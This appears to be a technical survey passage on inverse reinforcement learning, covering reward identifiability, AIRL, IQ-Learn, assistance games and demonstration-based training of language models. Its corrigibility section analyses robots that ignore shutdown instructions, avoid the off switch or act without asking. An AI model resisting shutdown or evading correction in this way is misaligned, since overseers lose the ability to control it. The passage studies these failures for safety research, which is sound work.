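When GAIL's learner matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every state-action pair. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this discriminator is useless as a reward, since a new policy would receive the same reward whatever it did. Stopping training earlier doesn't help, because the discriminator's log-odds then give only the density ratio between the expert and one partly trained learner.

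Another idea is to find a Q-function that fits the expert's behaviour and work back to the reward. This requires Q to satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets Q(s,a) equal to the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next state and action. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides. Kang shows that its average under the occupancy measure is

E_π[Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)] = (1−γ) E[Q(s₀,a₀)] − E_π[r(s,a)]

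An occupancy measure therefore constrains only a weighted average of the errors, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. The table uses the A/B example, with a reward of 1 in A, a reward of 0 in B and no entropy bonus. It compares the correct Q-values for the expert's policy with a wrong set.

| | Occupancy | Correct Q | Wrong Q | Bellman error of wrong Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.286 | 4.21 | 3.57 | −0.64 |
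| A, leave | 0.071 | 1.00 | 3.57 | 2.57 |
| B | 0.643 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted errors of the wrong Q add up to zero, but the rewards calculated from that Q are 0.36 for staying and 3.57 for leaving, while the true rewards are both 1. GAIL's policy step usually trains a value function too, but that function is fitted to the discriminator's reward, so it contains no extra information about the expert's reward.

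### Two rewards with the same optimal policy

Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy would not determine the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same if the reward changes to

r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of state. This is reward shaping, and the Φ terms cancel along a run as the V terms did in CoPT-AIL's initial reward.

Suppose an agent in state S can press a left button to enter room X or a right button to enter room Y. The run ends after one step in either room, and γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 0.9 in S, 1 in X and 0 in Y.

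| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S, press left | 0 | 0 |
| S, press right | 0 | −0.9 |
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |

Under the true reward, pressing left has a return of 0.9 and pressing right has a return of 0. Under the shaped reward, the returns are 0 and −0.9, so left is still better by 0.9. If an electrician then swaps the wires, so that left leads to Y and right to X, pressing right has the higher return under the true reward, but pressing left still has the higher return under the shaped reward.

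This happens because the shaped reward is a fixed number for each state and action. If it depended explicitly on the next state, γΦ(s′) would change with the wiring, and right would correctly rank higher. Such a reward is also a counterexample to a theorem Fu and colleagues state, that only a reward depending on the current state alone can remain valid under all dynamics.

Two rewards produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term averaged over next states, a result Kang cites from Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and others (2021). More demonstrations from the same environment cannot distinguish such rewards.

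### What AIRL recovers

AIRL builds shaping into the discriminator in order to separate it from the reward:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to represent the reward and h the shaping function. At the saddle point, the learner matches the expert and D is ½, so f must equal log π_E(a|s). By the softmax formula, this is Q(s,a) − V(s), the soft advantage. Kang notes that the advantage contains no more information than the expert's action probabilities, which cloning also estimates. Any further information about the reward must come from splitting f into g and h.

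The split works under certain conditions. Suppose that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics are deterministic. Let Δ = h − V and δ = g − r be the errors in the two learned functions. Since f equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) at the saddle point,

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

for every possible transition from s to s′. If two actions lead from s to different states, Δ must be equal in those two states, because the other terms are the same. When enough of these comparisons link all the states together, Δ is a constant c everywhere, and g(s) = r(s) + (1−γ)c. AIRL has then recovered the true reward up to a constant.

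The A/B example meets the conditions, because A can lead to itself or to B. For an expert that stays 80% of the time, the solution is a reward about 0.07 lower in A than in B.

If g could also depend on the action, h could be any function at all. Setting h(B) to 0 and h(A) to 0, 1.61 or 2.61 gives these rewards, all of which fit the expert perfectly:

| h(A) | Reward for staying | Reward for leaving |
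|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 1.61 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 2.61 | 0.04 | 1 |

Restricting g to the state removes this freedom, but the expert's actual reward may still depend on the action. If the expert really gets a reward of 1 for leaving, AIRL still finds the difference of 0.07 between A and B, and nothing in the demonstrations contradicts it.

If an action can lead randomly to state X or state Y, h usually differs between them, so f depends on the outcome while log π_E does not. The discriminator then cannot output ½ for both outcomes. Zhan and others (2024) address this by replacing h(s′) with its average under a learned transition model. Kang shows that the reward can still be ambiguous after this change. Suppose one action leads to X or Y with equal probability and another always leads to Z. Errors in h of 1 at X, −1 at Y and 0 at Z average to 0 for both actions, so they cannot be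 detected from the expert's choice between the actions.

Varied dynamics make a hidden error in the learned reward unlikely. Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in small tasks with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transitions. Each state gives three comparisons between actions, so a hidden error would have to satisfy 48 equations with 16 unknowns.

Whether the reward can be reused also depends on how the states are connected. A walker that always alternates feet can reach only right-foot states from a left-foot state, and only left-foot states from a right-foot state, so the demonstrations never show a choice between the two groups. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward in every left-foot state and subtracting 0.9 in every right-foot state would not change any of the walker's decisions. If the same reward later trained a robot that could hop, the extra 1 per step would encourage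 it to hop on its left foot. Letting the original walker stand still would connect the two groups and remove the ambiguity.

All of this assumes that training reaches an exact saddle point. If it stops earlier, f partly reflects the current learner and discriminator, so even a correct split of f would not give the expert's reward.

### The reward that IQ-Learn selects

IQ-Learn computes its reward from Q, and this reward has the same ambiguity. Adding any function c(s) to Q raises V by c(s), so the softmax policy does not change. The implied reward changes by c(s) − γE[c(s′)], which averages (1−γ)E[c(s₀)] over the expert's occupancy measure. But IQ-Learn's objective also subtracts (1−γ)E[V(s₀)], which rises by the same amount, so the total of its data-fitting terms is the same for every c.

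In the A/B example, adding 1 to both Q-values in A changes the reward for staying from −0.06 to 0.04 and the reward for leaving from 0 to 1. The average reward rises by 0.1, but the starting-value term cancels the gain, so only the regulariser distinguishes the two versions. The squared reward averages about 0.001 in the first and 0.072 in the second, so the quadratic penalty favours the first, even if the expert's true reward for leaving is 1. Preferring small rewards may be a sensible default, but it isn't evidence of what the expert's true reward is.

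### Fixing the reward of one action

Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity by choosing an anchor action in each state and specifying its reward. Kang illustrates this with a version of Rust's 1987 bus maintenance model in which the anchor action is replacing the engine and the cost of a new engine is known in advance.

Write a₀ for the anchor. The softmax formula gives log π_E(a₀|s) = Q(s,a₀) − V(s). Substituting the soft value equation for Q(s,a₀) and rearranging gives

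V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γE[V(s′)|s,a₀] − log π_E(a₀|s)

The anchor's reward is known, and the data provide estimates of the expert's policy and the transitions, so V is the only unknown. Repeated substitution leads to a unique solution, as it does for the soft value equations. Then Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π_E(a|s) for every other action, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q gives that action's reward. Unlike AIRL, this method allows random transitions and rewards that depend on the action.

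In the A/B example, with leaving as the anchor, staying has a reward of −0.06 if the reward for leaving is set to 0, and 0.04 if it is set to 1.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. But setting the anchor to the wrong value can still make predictions about a new environment inaccurate. Suppose the exit from A jams, so that trying to leave returns the agent to A. If the attempt is really worth 1, a softmax policy makes it 72% of the time. An analyst who had assumed a value of 0 would predict 52%.

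*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), which Kang co-wrote, turns the argument into an algorithm called GLADIUS. It trains Q on recorded data alone, without modelling the transitions, and its loss has two parts:

- the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which fixes the differences between Q-values in each state;
- the squared Bellman error at steps where the expert took the anchor action, which fixes their overall level.

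Because each recorded step includes only one next state, the squared error has the same bias as IQ-Learn's penalty. GLADIUS trains a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict the average of V(s′), and subtracts γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))² from the squared error. In the earlier example, where V(s′) is 0 or 2 with equal probability, ζ is 1 and the correction of 0.81 cancels the bias exactly. GLADIUS also uses ζ to compute the reward, Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

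Training alternates between Q and ζ. This is a minimax problem, but its inner problem is just a regression. Kang gives conditions under which the statistical error in Q shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N recorded transitions. One condition is that the network can represent the true Q. The conditions hold for suitable linear models and for very wide networks whose parameters barely change during training. GLADIUS can recover rewards only for state-action pairs that the data cover. It also needs a credible anchor, which is easier to find for a shopper, who can choose to buy nothing, than for a robot whose every movement has an unknown reward.

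### Training a new policy on the old reward

Knowing which rewards are equivalent in theory doesn't ensure that a new policy can learn from any of them. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) took the final reward from a GAIL-style algorithm and trained new policies on it in the same simulated environment. On Ant, the new policy's return was negative. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, learning stalled at a suboptimal level.

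Classical methods such as maximum entropy IRL find a new best policy after every reward update, so they repeatedly check that the reward can produce good behaviour. GAIL's discriminator trains mostly on states that the latest learner visits, whereas a new policy starts out in very different ones. Sapora and colleagues made three main changes, and called the result IRL++:

- training the discriminator on runs from all past policies;
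- averaging the rewards of five discriminators, each trained with its own learner;
- occasionally restarting a learner from random parameters, less often as training continues.

New policies did much better on these rewards, but learned slowly on Walker and Ant. Sapora and colleagues point out that IRL does not favour rewards that are easy to learn from, because shaping does not affect the gap in return between expert and learner. In the button example, the shaped reward penalises the wrong button immediately, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead to the rooms.

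EvIL adds a shaping function Φ to the IRL++ reward and improves it by evolution. In each generation, it trains a policy with each of 64 random variations of Φ, then moves Φ towards the variations that led to faster learning. Over 300 generations this takes 19,200 training runs, so it is practical only with a fast simulator. The shaping term depends explicitly on the next state, so it should not change which policy is best in a new environment.

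With 100 demonstrations, EvIL's new policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. They also outperformed cloning and IRL++ when the simulator replaced 5% of actions with random ones, and when the robots had different limb lengths and joint ranges. Using the expert's own value function for Φ helped on Ant but slowed learning on the other three robots. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the value function is accurate only in states the expert visits.

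Diwan and colleagues ran a similar test on TRIRL, which carries its reward forward from one update to the next. They froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it, first in the original environment and then with changed dynamics. Scores are scaled so that an expert in the same environment gets about 1.

| | TRIRL | AIRL | NEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze, original training | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
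| Point Maze, retrained | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Point Maze, maze flipped | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Ant, original training | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Ant, retrained | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Ant, front legs disabled | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Half-Cheetah, original training | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Half-Cheetah, retrained | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Half-Cheetah, headwind | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah, Martian gravity | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
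| Hopper, original training | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Hopper, retrained | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The Hopper results show why imitation scores are a poor guide to reward quality. AIRL was ahead during training, but a new policy trained on its reward scored over 80% lower than the original, while one trained on TRIRL's reward scored about a quarter lower. NEAR's training and retraining scores are the same because it fixes its reward before policy training begins. The expert for Ant with disabled legs had a lower return, so TRIRL's higher score on that task does not mean that the changed task suited its reward better.

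Fu and colleagues introduced the flipped maze and the disabled Ant, and reported that AIRL's rewards produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour in their transfer tests. Diwan and colleagues got conflicting results, with only some of the AIRL and NEAR runs reaching any meaningful performance. AIRL's scores in the flipped maze varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.64, about ten times the average score.

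These tests used a version of TRIRL whose reward is linear in learned features. Diwan and colleagues say that such restrictions can greatly improve the reward, so the table does not show how much of TRIRL's lead comes from its training method. They acknowledge that shaping ambiguity still affects TRIRL, so a reward that works after one change in the dynamics may not work after another. On Half-Cheetah, TRIRL scored 0.63 in a headwind but only 0.30 under Martian gravity.

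## What if the demonstrator cooperates with the learner?

The methods so far learn from recordings of someone pursuing their own task. In ML-IRL and RILe, a reward model and a policy cooperate within one training algorithm, and the demonstrator takes no part. A demonstrator can also cooperate with the learner. If the demonstrator knows the goal and the learner has to work it out, both do better when the demonstrator acts in ways that make the goal clear, which may differ from how an expert would act alone.

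### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot, which later papers usually call an assistance game. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action, and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. Both players know the prior distribution of θ, but only the human knows the value of θ. Each sees the other's actions, and both get the same reward.

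The robot maximises the expected discounted sum of this reward, averaged over its beliefs about θ, which it updates after each human action. Its objective does not include resembling the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. If it adopted the person's reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, it receives reward when the person gets coffee.

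Games in which players have private information are usually extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. Only θ is hidden, so the robot can act optimally using just the current state and its beliefs about θ.

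The POMDP can still be very large. With four human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator chooses among 4^10 (about a million) rules at every step. The solution also assumes that the two players can agree on a strategy before the human learns θ, which real people and robots usually cannot do.

### Why expert demonstrations can be poor lessons

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that the best teacher may not act like an expert. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1−θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

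Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Reward now | Robot makes | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
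| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 in reward now to gain 4.1 later. This kind of teaching increases the total reward whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total only from 69 to 69.27, but the total would be only 69.28 even if the robot knew θ from the start.

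A teacher may also visit a worse state to give the learner information. Suppose a building's west wing has one room, worth 3 per step, and its east wing has two rooms, one worth 2 and the other worth 0. The robot does not know which east room is better, and treats time spent in a room as evidence of its value. In a two-step demonstration, an expert stays in the west room and earns 6. A teacher spends one step there and one in the better east room, and earns 5. The robot then works for ten steps in one of the two wings, chosen with equal probability. If it works in the east wing, the lesson raises its expected reward from 10 to 20. The teacher therefore gives up 1 during the demonstration to raise the robot's expected reward by 5.

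Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar idea in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator moved around a grid, and a robot used maximum entropy IRL to infer the reward. The robot then started from a random position and maximised the reward it had inferred. The teaching demonstrator chose the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the feature totals the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets the weight given to teaching. In one example, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, while the teacher visited both areas of high reward.

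The researchers compared the two demonstrators on 500 random rewards, with either three or ten features. The teacher did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, the error in the estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour implied by the true and estimated rewards. The differences were highly significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001), but these statistics don't measure the size of the benefit. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment did not test whether people teach this way.

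Teaching worked best when the robot expected the demonstrator to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between rewards with the same best path.

### Treating an action as a message

The robot in these examples still assumes that it is watching an expert. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this assumption can prevent a person from correcting the robot. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

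Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability of 0.2. An expert building the wide shape must place a block at the side, while one building the tall shape could start with either block. If the person places a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the wide shape to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = ⅓

The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it places its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by placing its block at the side. So someone who wants the wide shape cannot get it. This happens whenever the prior probability of the wide shape is below ⅓, no matter how rational the robot assumes the person to be.

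In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot works out what a person would do if they anticipated this misunderstanding. Someone who wants the tall shape should start on top, because that rules out the wide one, so a block at the side signals the wide shape. The more rational the robot assumes the person to be, the closer its belief in the wide shape gets to certainty. The method requires that each goal has its own signal and that signalling takes the person no extra effort. It then takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

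Other researchers have objected that such a robot depends more on its model of the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not the model is accurate, the robot responds more to the person's actions and so gives them more control. But this can lead to more mistakes if the person is not trying to send a signal. Suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time, and those who want the tall shape start with either block equally often. The robot that expects a signal then builds the right shape 60% of the time, while the robot that assumes an expert is right 80% of the time. If people do signal, the robot that expects a signal is always right and the other is still right 80% of the time.

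### What the approach avoids and what it assumes

An assistance game avoids some of the problems of occupancy matching because the robot uses the demonstration only as evidence about the reward, so it can act from a different position and with different abilities. By contrast, a robot that matched the teacher's visits in the two-wing building would divide its time between the wings even when it could stay in the better one. In the office-supplies example, a robot that copied the human would make two items, although it can make 90 or more.

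Several rewards may still fit the person's behaviour, so the robot keeps a probability for each. This works only if the prior includes the true reward. The robot also needs an accurate model of how the person chooses actions and a computationally practical way to plan under uncertainty.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Uncertainty about the reward can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by the researchers who introduced CIRL, shows this. Suppose a robot is considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead proposes the action and the human blocks it whenever it is harmful, the average is 6.

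Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that this reason can disappear if the robot's model contains an error. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the robot will choose the risky action whatever the human teaches it about θ.

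In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better. Carey points out that the earlier theorems assume the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

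If the programmers force the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty robot may then avoid situations in which the human can give the instruction. Carey considers two changes to the reward that might prevent this:

- A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down unnecessarily.
- Compensating the robot for what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button costs it something, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit.

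He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to disable it.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an Alignment Forum post, examines other assumptions behind the result. (A corrigible system lets people correct it.) One assumption is that the human makes no mistakes. If the robot in the off-switch example were 95% sure that its action was beneficial, acting would be worth 9. Asking a human who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time would be worth only 8.5, so the robot would act without asking. Another assumption is that the game has only one round. With more rounds, a robot may ignore a shutdown instruction so that it can propose something else. Giving the human a "wait" option fixes this, because the robot can then take "shut down" to mean that it has nothing useful left to propose.

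In a comment on the post, a co-author replies to Carey that CIRL's creators never claimed it would work under his assumptions, and that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. The co-author also argues that strict obedience may be undesirable, since a household robot that asked permission before every small action would be useless. In the post's examples, disobedient robots usually pause or gather more information instead of carrying out the rejected action. That makes their disobedience less worrying, but Carey's faulty robot does carry out the harmful action.

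A later paper, *Human Control* (2023), proves that a CIRL agent follows shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. The second condition is demanding because people may most need a shutdown button when they have noticed something the agent has missed.

### Solving larger games

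Even with a correct model, finding good strategies is hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. With only ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies.

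Their algorithms run in polynomial time and achieve an average reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, one that changes strategy rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt.

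*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger game without such guarantees. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. There are over 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. The reward is +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, using a fixed model of the human. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. Its neural network outputs a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the house plan, and a prediction of the human's next action. The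 search uses the last two to simulate what might happen next.

The table shows results for 1,000 test runs on houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

| | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with extra training aids | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

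AssistanceZero did just as well when tested with only its trained policy and no search, so extra computation does not explain its lead.

The choice of human model also mattered. Models that simply maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. A model cloned from 18 recorded sessions by five people predicted actions better, but completed only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people completed 95%. Combining the clone with search raised this to 91%, and such combined models produced the best assistants.

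Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero, an assistant trained with the combined model, on 16 people. Each person built the same house alone and with three assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, an expert human 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert 1.7. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of building actions people needed. When someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, it could infer the mistake and remove the other extra blocks.

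The comparison with imitation is less conclusive than it appears from the ratings. The imitating assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions but had only nine sessions of the expert helping someone, whereas AssistanceZero could practise helping in simulation, where the training algorithm had access to the correct plans. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the study did not test what happens when a person wants something the assistant's prior excludes.

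## Do the same problems arise in language models trained on demonstrations?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process is a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text.

Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, give the occupancy measure for this process. If s is a text with n tokens written so far and x is the next token, then

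ρ(s,x) = (1−γ) γ^n P(s followed by x)

A language model can produce any given text in only one way and at only one step, so its occupancy measure gives the probability of every possible text. Two models with the same occupancy measure therefore produce the same distribution of complete responses.

For example, suppose an expert writes "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time, with each word a single token. With γ = 0.9, the occupancy of writing "York" after "New" is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, and the occupancy of writing "Angeles" after "New" is zero. A model that matches these values never writes "New Angeles". A policy conditioned only on the word's position could write "New Angeles" a quarter of the time, which is the failure in the earlier two-choice example.

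The other problems remain. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 ten-token responses, but a training set often has just one response per prompt. A reward and a policy trained against each other can still cycle.

### What supervised fine-tuning already matches

Supervised fine-tuning continues training an existing model on prompts paired with good responses. It maximises the log-probability of each recorded token given the recorded text before it, so it is behavioural cloning. This minimises the KL divergence from the expert's distribution of responses to the model's.

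Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the KL divergence between the model's and the expert's occupancy measures into a part for states and a part for actions. They argue that fine-tuning reduces the action part, while IRL also trains the model to match the expert's states. But when each action only appends a token, a model can reach a different text only by choosing a different token earlier, so the state part is always γ/(1−γ) times the action part.

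Suppose the model chooses between "New" and "Los" correctly, but picks the wrong second word 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the action part of the divergence is 0.0095 and the state part is 0.085, nine times as large. Fine-tuning that gives slightly more weight to early tokens therefore already minimises the whole divergence. Cundy and Ermon's objective reduces to this weighted likelihood in a limiting case.

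Any advantage of IRL must then come from something other than matching states. It may come from changing which errors the model makes when it cannot copy the expert exactly. The KL divergence from expert to model heavily penalises giving low probability to anything the expert does, so a small model spreads its probability widely. Other divergences put more weight on avoiding text the expert would never write.

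Training on the model's own outputs could also teach it to recover from mistakes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token response is free of errors 37% of the time, and a 500-token response less than 1% of the time. Yet a model that can only append text can't return to the state it was in before a mistake. In a small artificial task, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that training on the learner's own data raised the success rate by over 11% when the learner could undo mistakes, but made no clear difference when it couldn't.

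### Token scores as Q-values

IQ-Learn suits text better than robotics. The vocabulary is finite, so the soft value V can be computed exactly by summing over tokens, and the method needs no separate actor. Appending a token is deterministic, so the squared reward has none of the bias that random transitions cause. A language model's logits can serve directly as Q-values.

SequenceMatch trains these scores with IQ-Learn and a χ² divergence between the expert's data and a mixture of the expert's and the model's data. It also adds a backspace action that deletes the last token, so the model can undo a mistake. To show the model how to use this action, Cundy and Ermon insert random tokens into the demonstrations, each followed by a backspace.

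They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on web text. The table gives MAUVE scores, which measure how closely generated text resembles human text and have a maximum of 1. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for repetition.

| Training method | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| Maximum likelihood with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| Maximum likelihood with unlikelihood training | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
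| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 |

Backspace did not help without the new objective. SequenceMatch's lead over unlikelihood training was within the margin of error, and SequenceMatch predicted the next token slightly worse than maximum likelihood did. On arithmetic questions, it was more accurate than cloning. When the researchers started its answers with wrong digits, it deleted them in all four published examples but did not always reach the right answer.

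Wulfmeier and colleagues used IQ-Learn without backspace and mostly without sampling from the model. Their objective is again the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty on large implied rewards. They tested it on summarisation, school mathematics and translation, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Gains in task performance were mostly small, while the variety of responses increased more. On English-to-German translation, the setting with the best validation score raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

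Sampling from the model as well made responses more varied but added little to task performance. It also slowed training. For the smallest model, an IQ-Learn update took 196 milliseconds without sampling, compared with 189 for ordinary fine-tuning, and sampling added another 443. However, sampling made the learned reward more informative. On one summarisation task, the reward's rank correlation with a standard quality measure was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for a reward taken from an ordinarily fine-tuned model. On mathematics, the correlation was only 0.17.

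GAIL was harder to train. It had to start from a fine-tuned model, and on one summarisation task it also needed the fine-tuning loss throughout training. The researchers found GAIL very difficult to stabilise with PaLM 2, a newer model. Part of the difficulty was the familiar bias towards long or short runs, which is worse here because a language model decides when to stop. The model can learn to end its response immediately when rewards are negative, and it often wrote up to the length limit when they were positive.

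### Critics that compare answers

More recent adversarial methods judge complete answers instead of single tokens. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, apply this to distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), needs only the teacher's text. A critic gives each answer a score D and minimises

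−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The student learns to raise its own score through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the best possible score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of the answer divided by the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. The reward is therefore only locally valid, as it is in GAIL.

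Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and about 200,000 prompts from real conversations. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the students on 500 test prompts:

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
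| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than fine-tuning, and the largest student trained with GAD scored slightly higher than the teacher's 51.7. In almost all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time. On Dolly, a set of prompts from a different source, fine-tuning lowered the scores of all three Qwen students, while GAD raised them. However, the largest GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens on the main test, compared with 329 for the teacher's and 319 for the fine-tuned student's. A judge that gives longer answers higher scores could account for some of the gain.

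Before adversarial training starts, GAD trains the student and the critic on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. When the critic skipped this stage, the 7B student scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that pretraining the policy helps little if the reward starts out poor. *SODA (2026)*, which studies the same distillation problem, describes fine-tuning on the teacher's answers as simple, stable and widely adopted.

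In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train models to reason from demonstrations that contain only final answers. The likelihood of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical to compute. Their method, RARO, uses the likelihood identity behind ML-IRL to replace this sum with a learned reward. Like ML-IRL, it uses a partly trained policy in place of the best response.

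RARO's critic also reasons before it judges. It sees an expert answer and a model answer to the same question, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics tasks, the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identifies the expert | 1 | 0 |
| Mistakes the model for the expert | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

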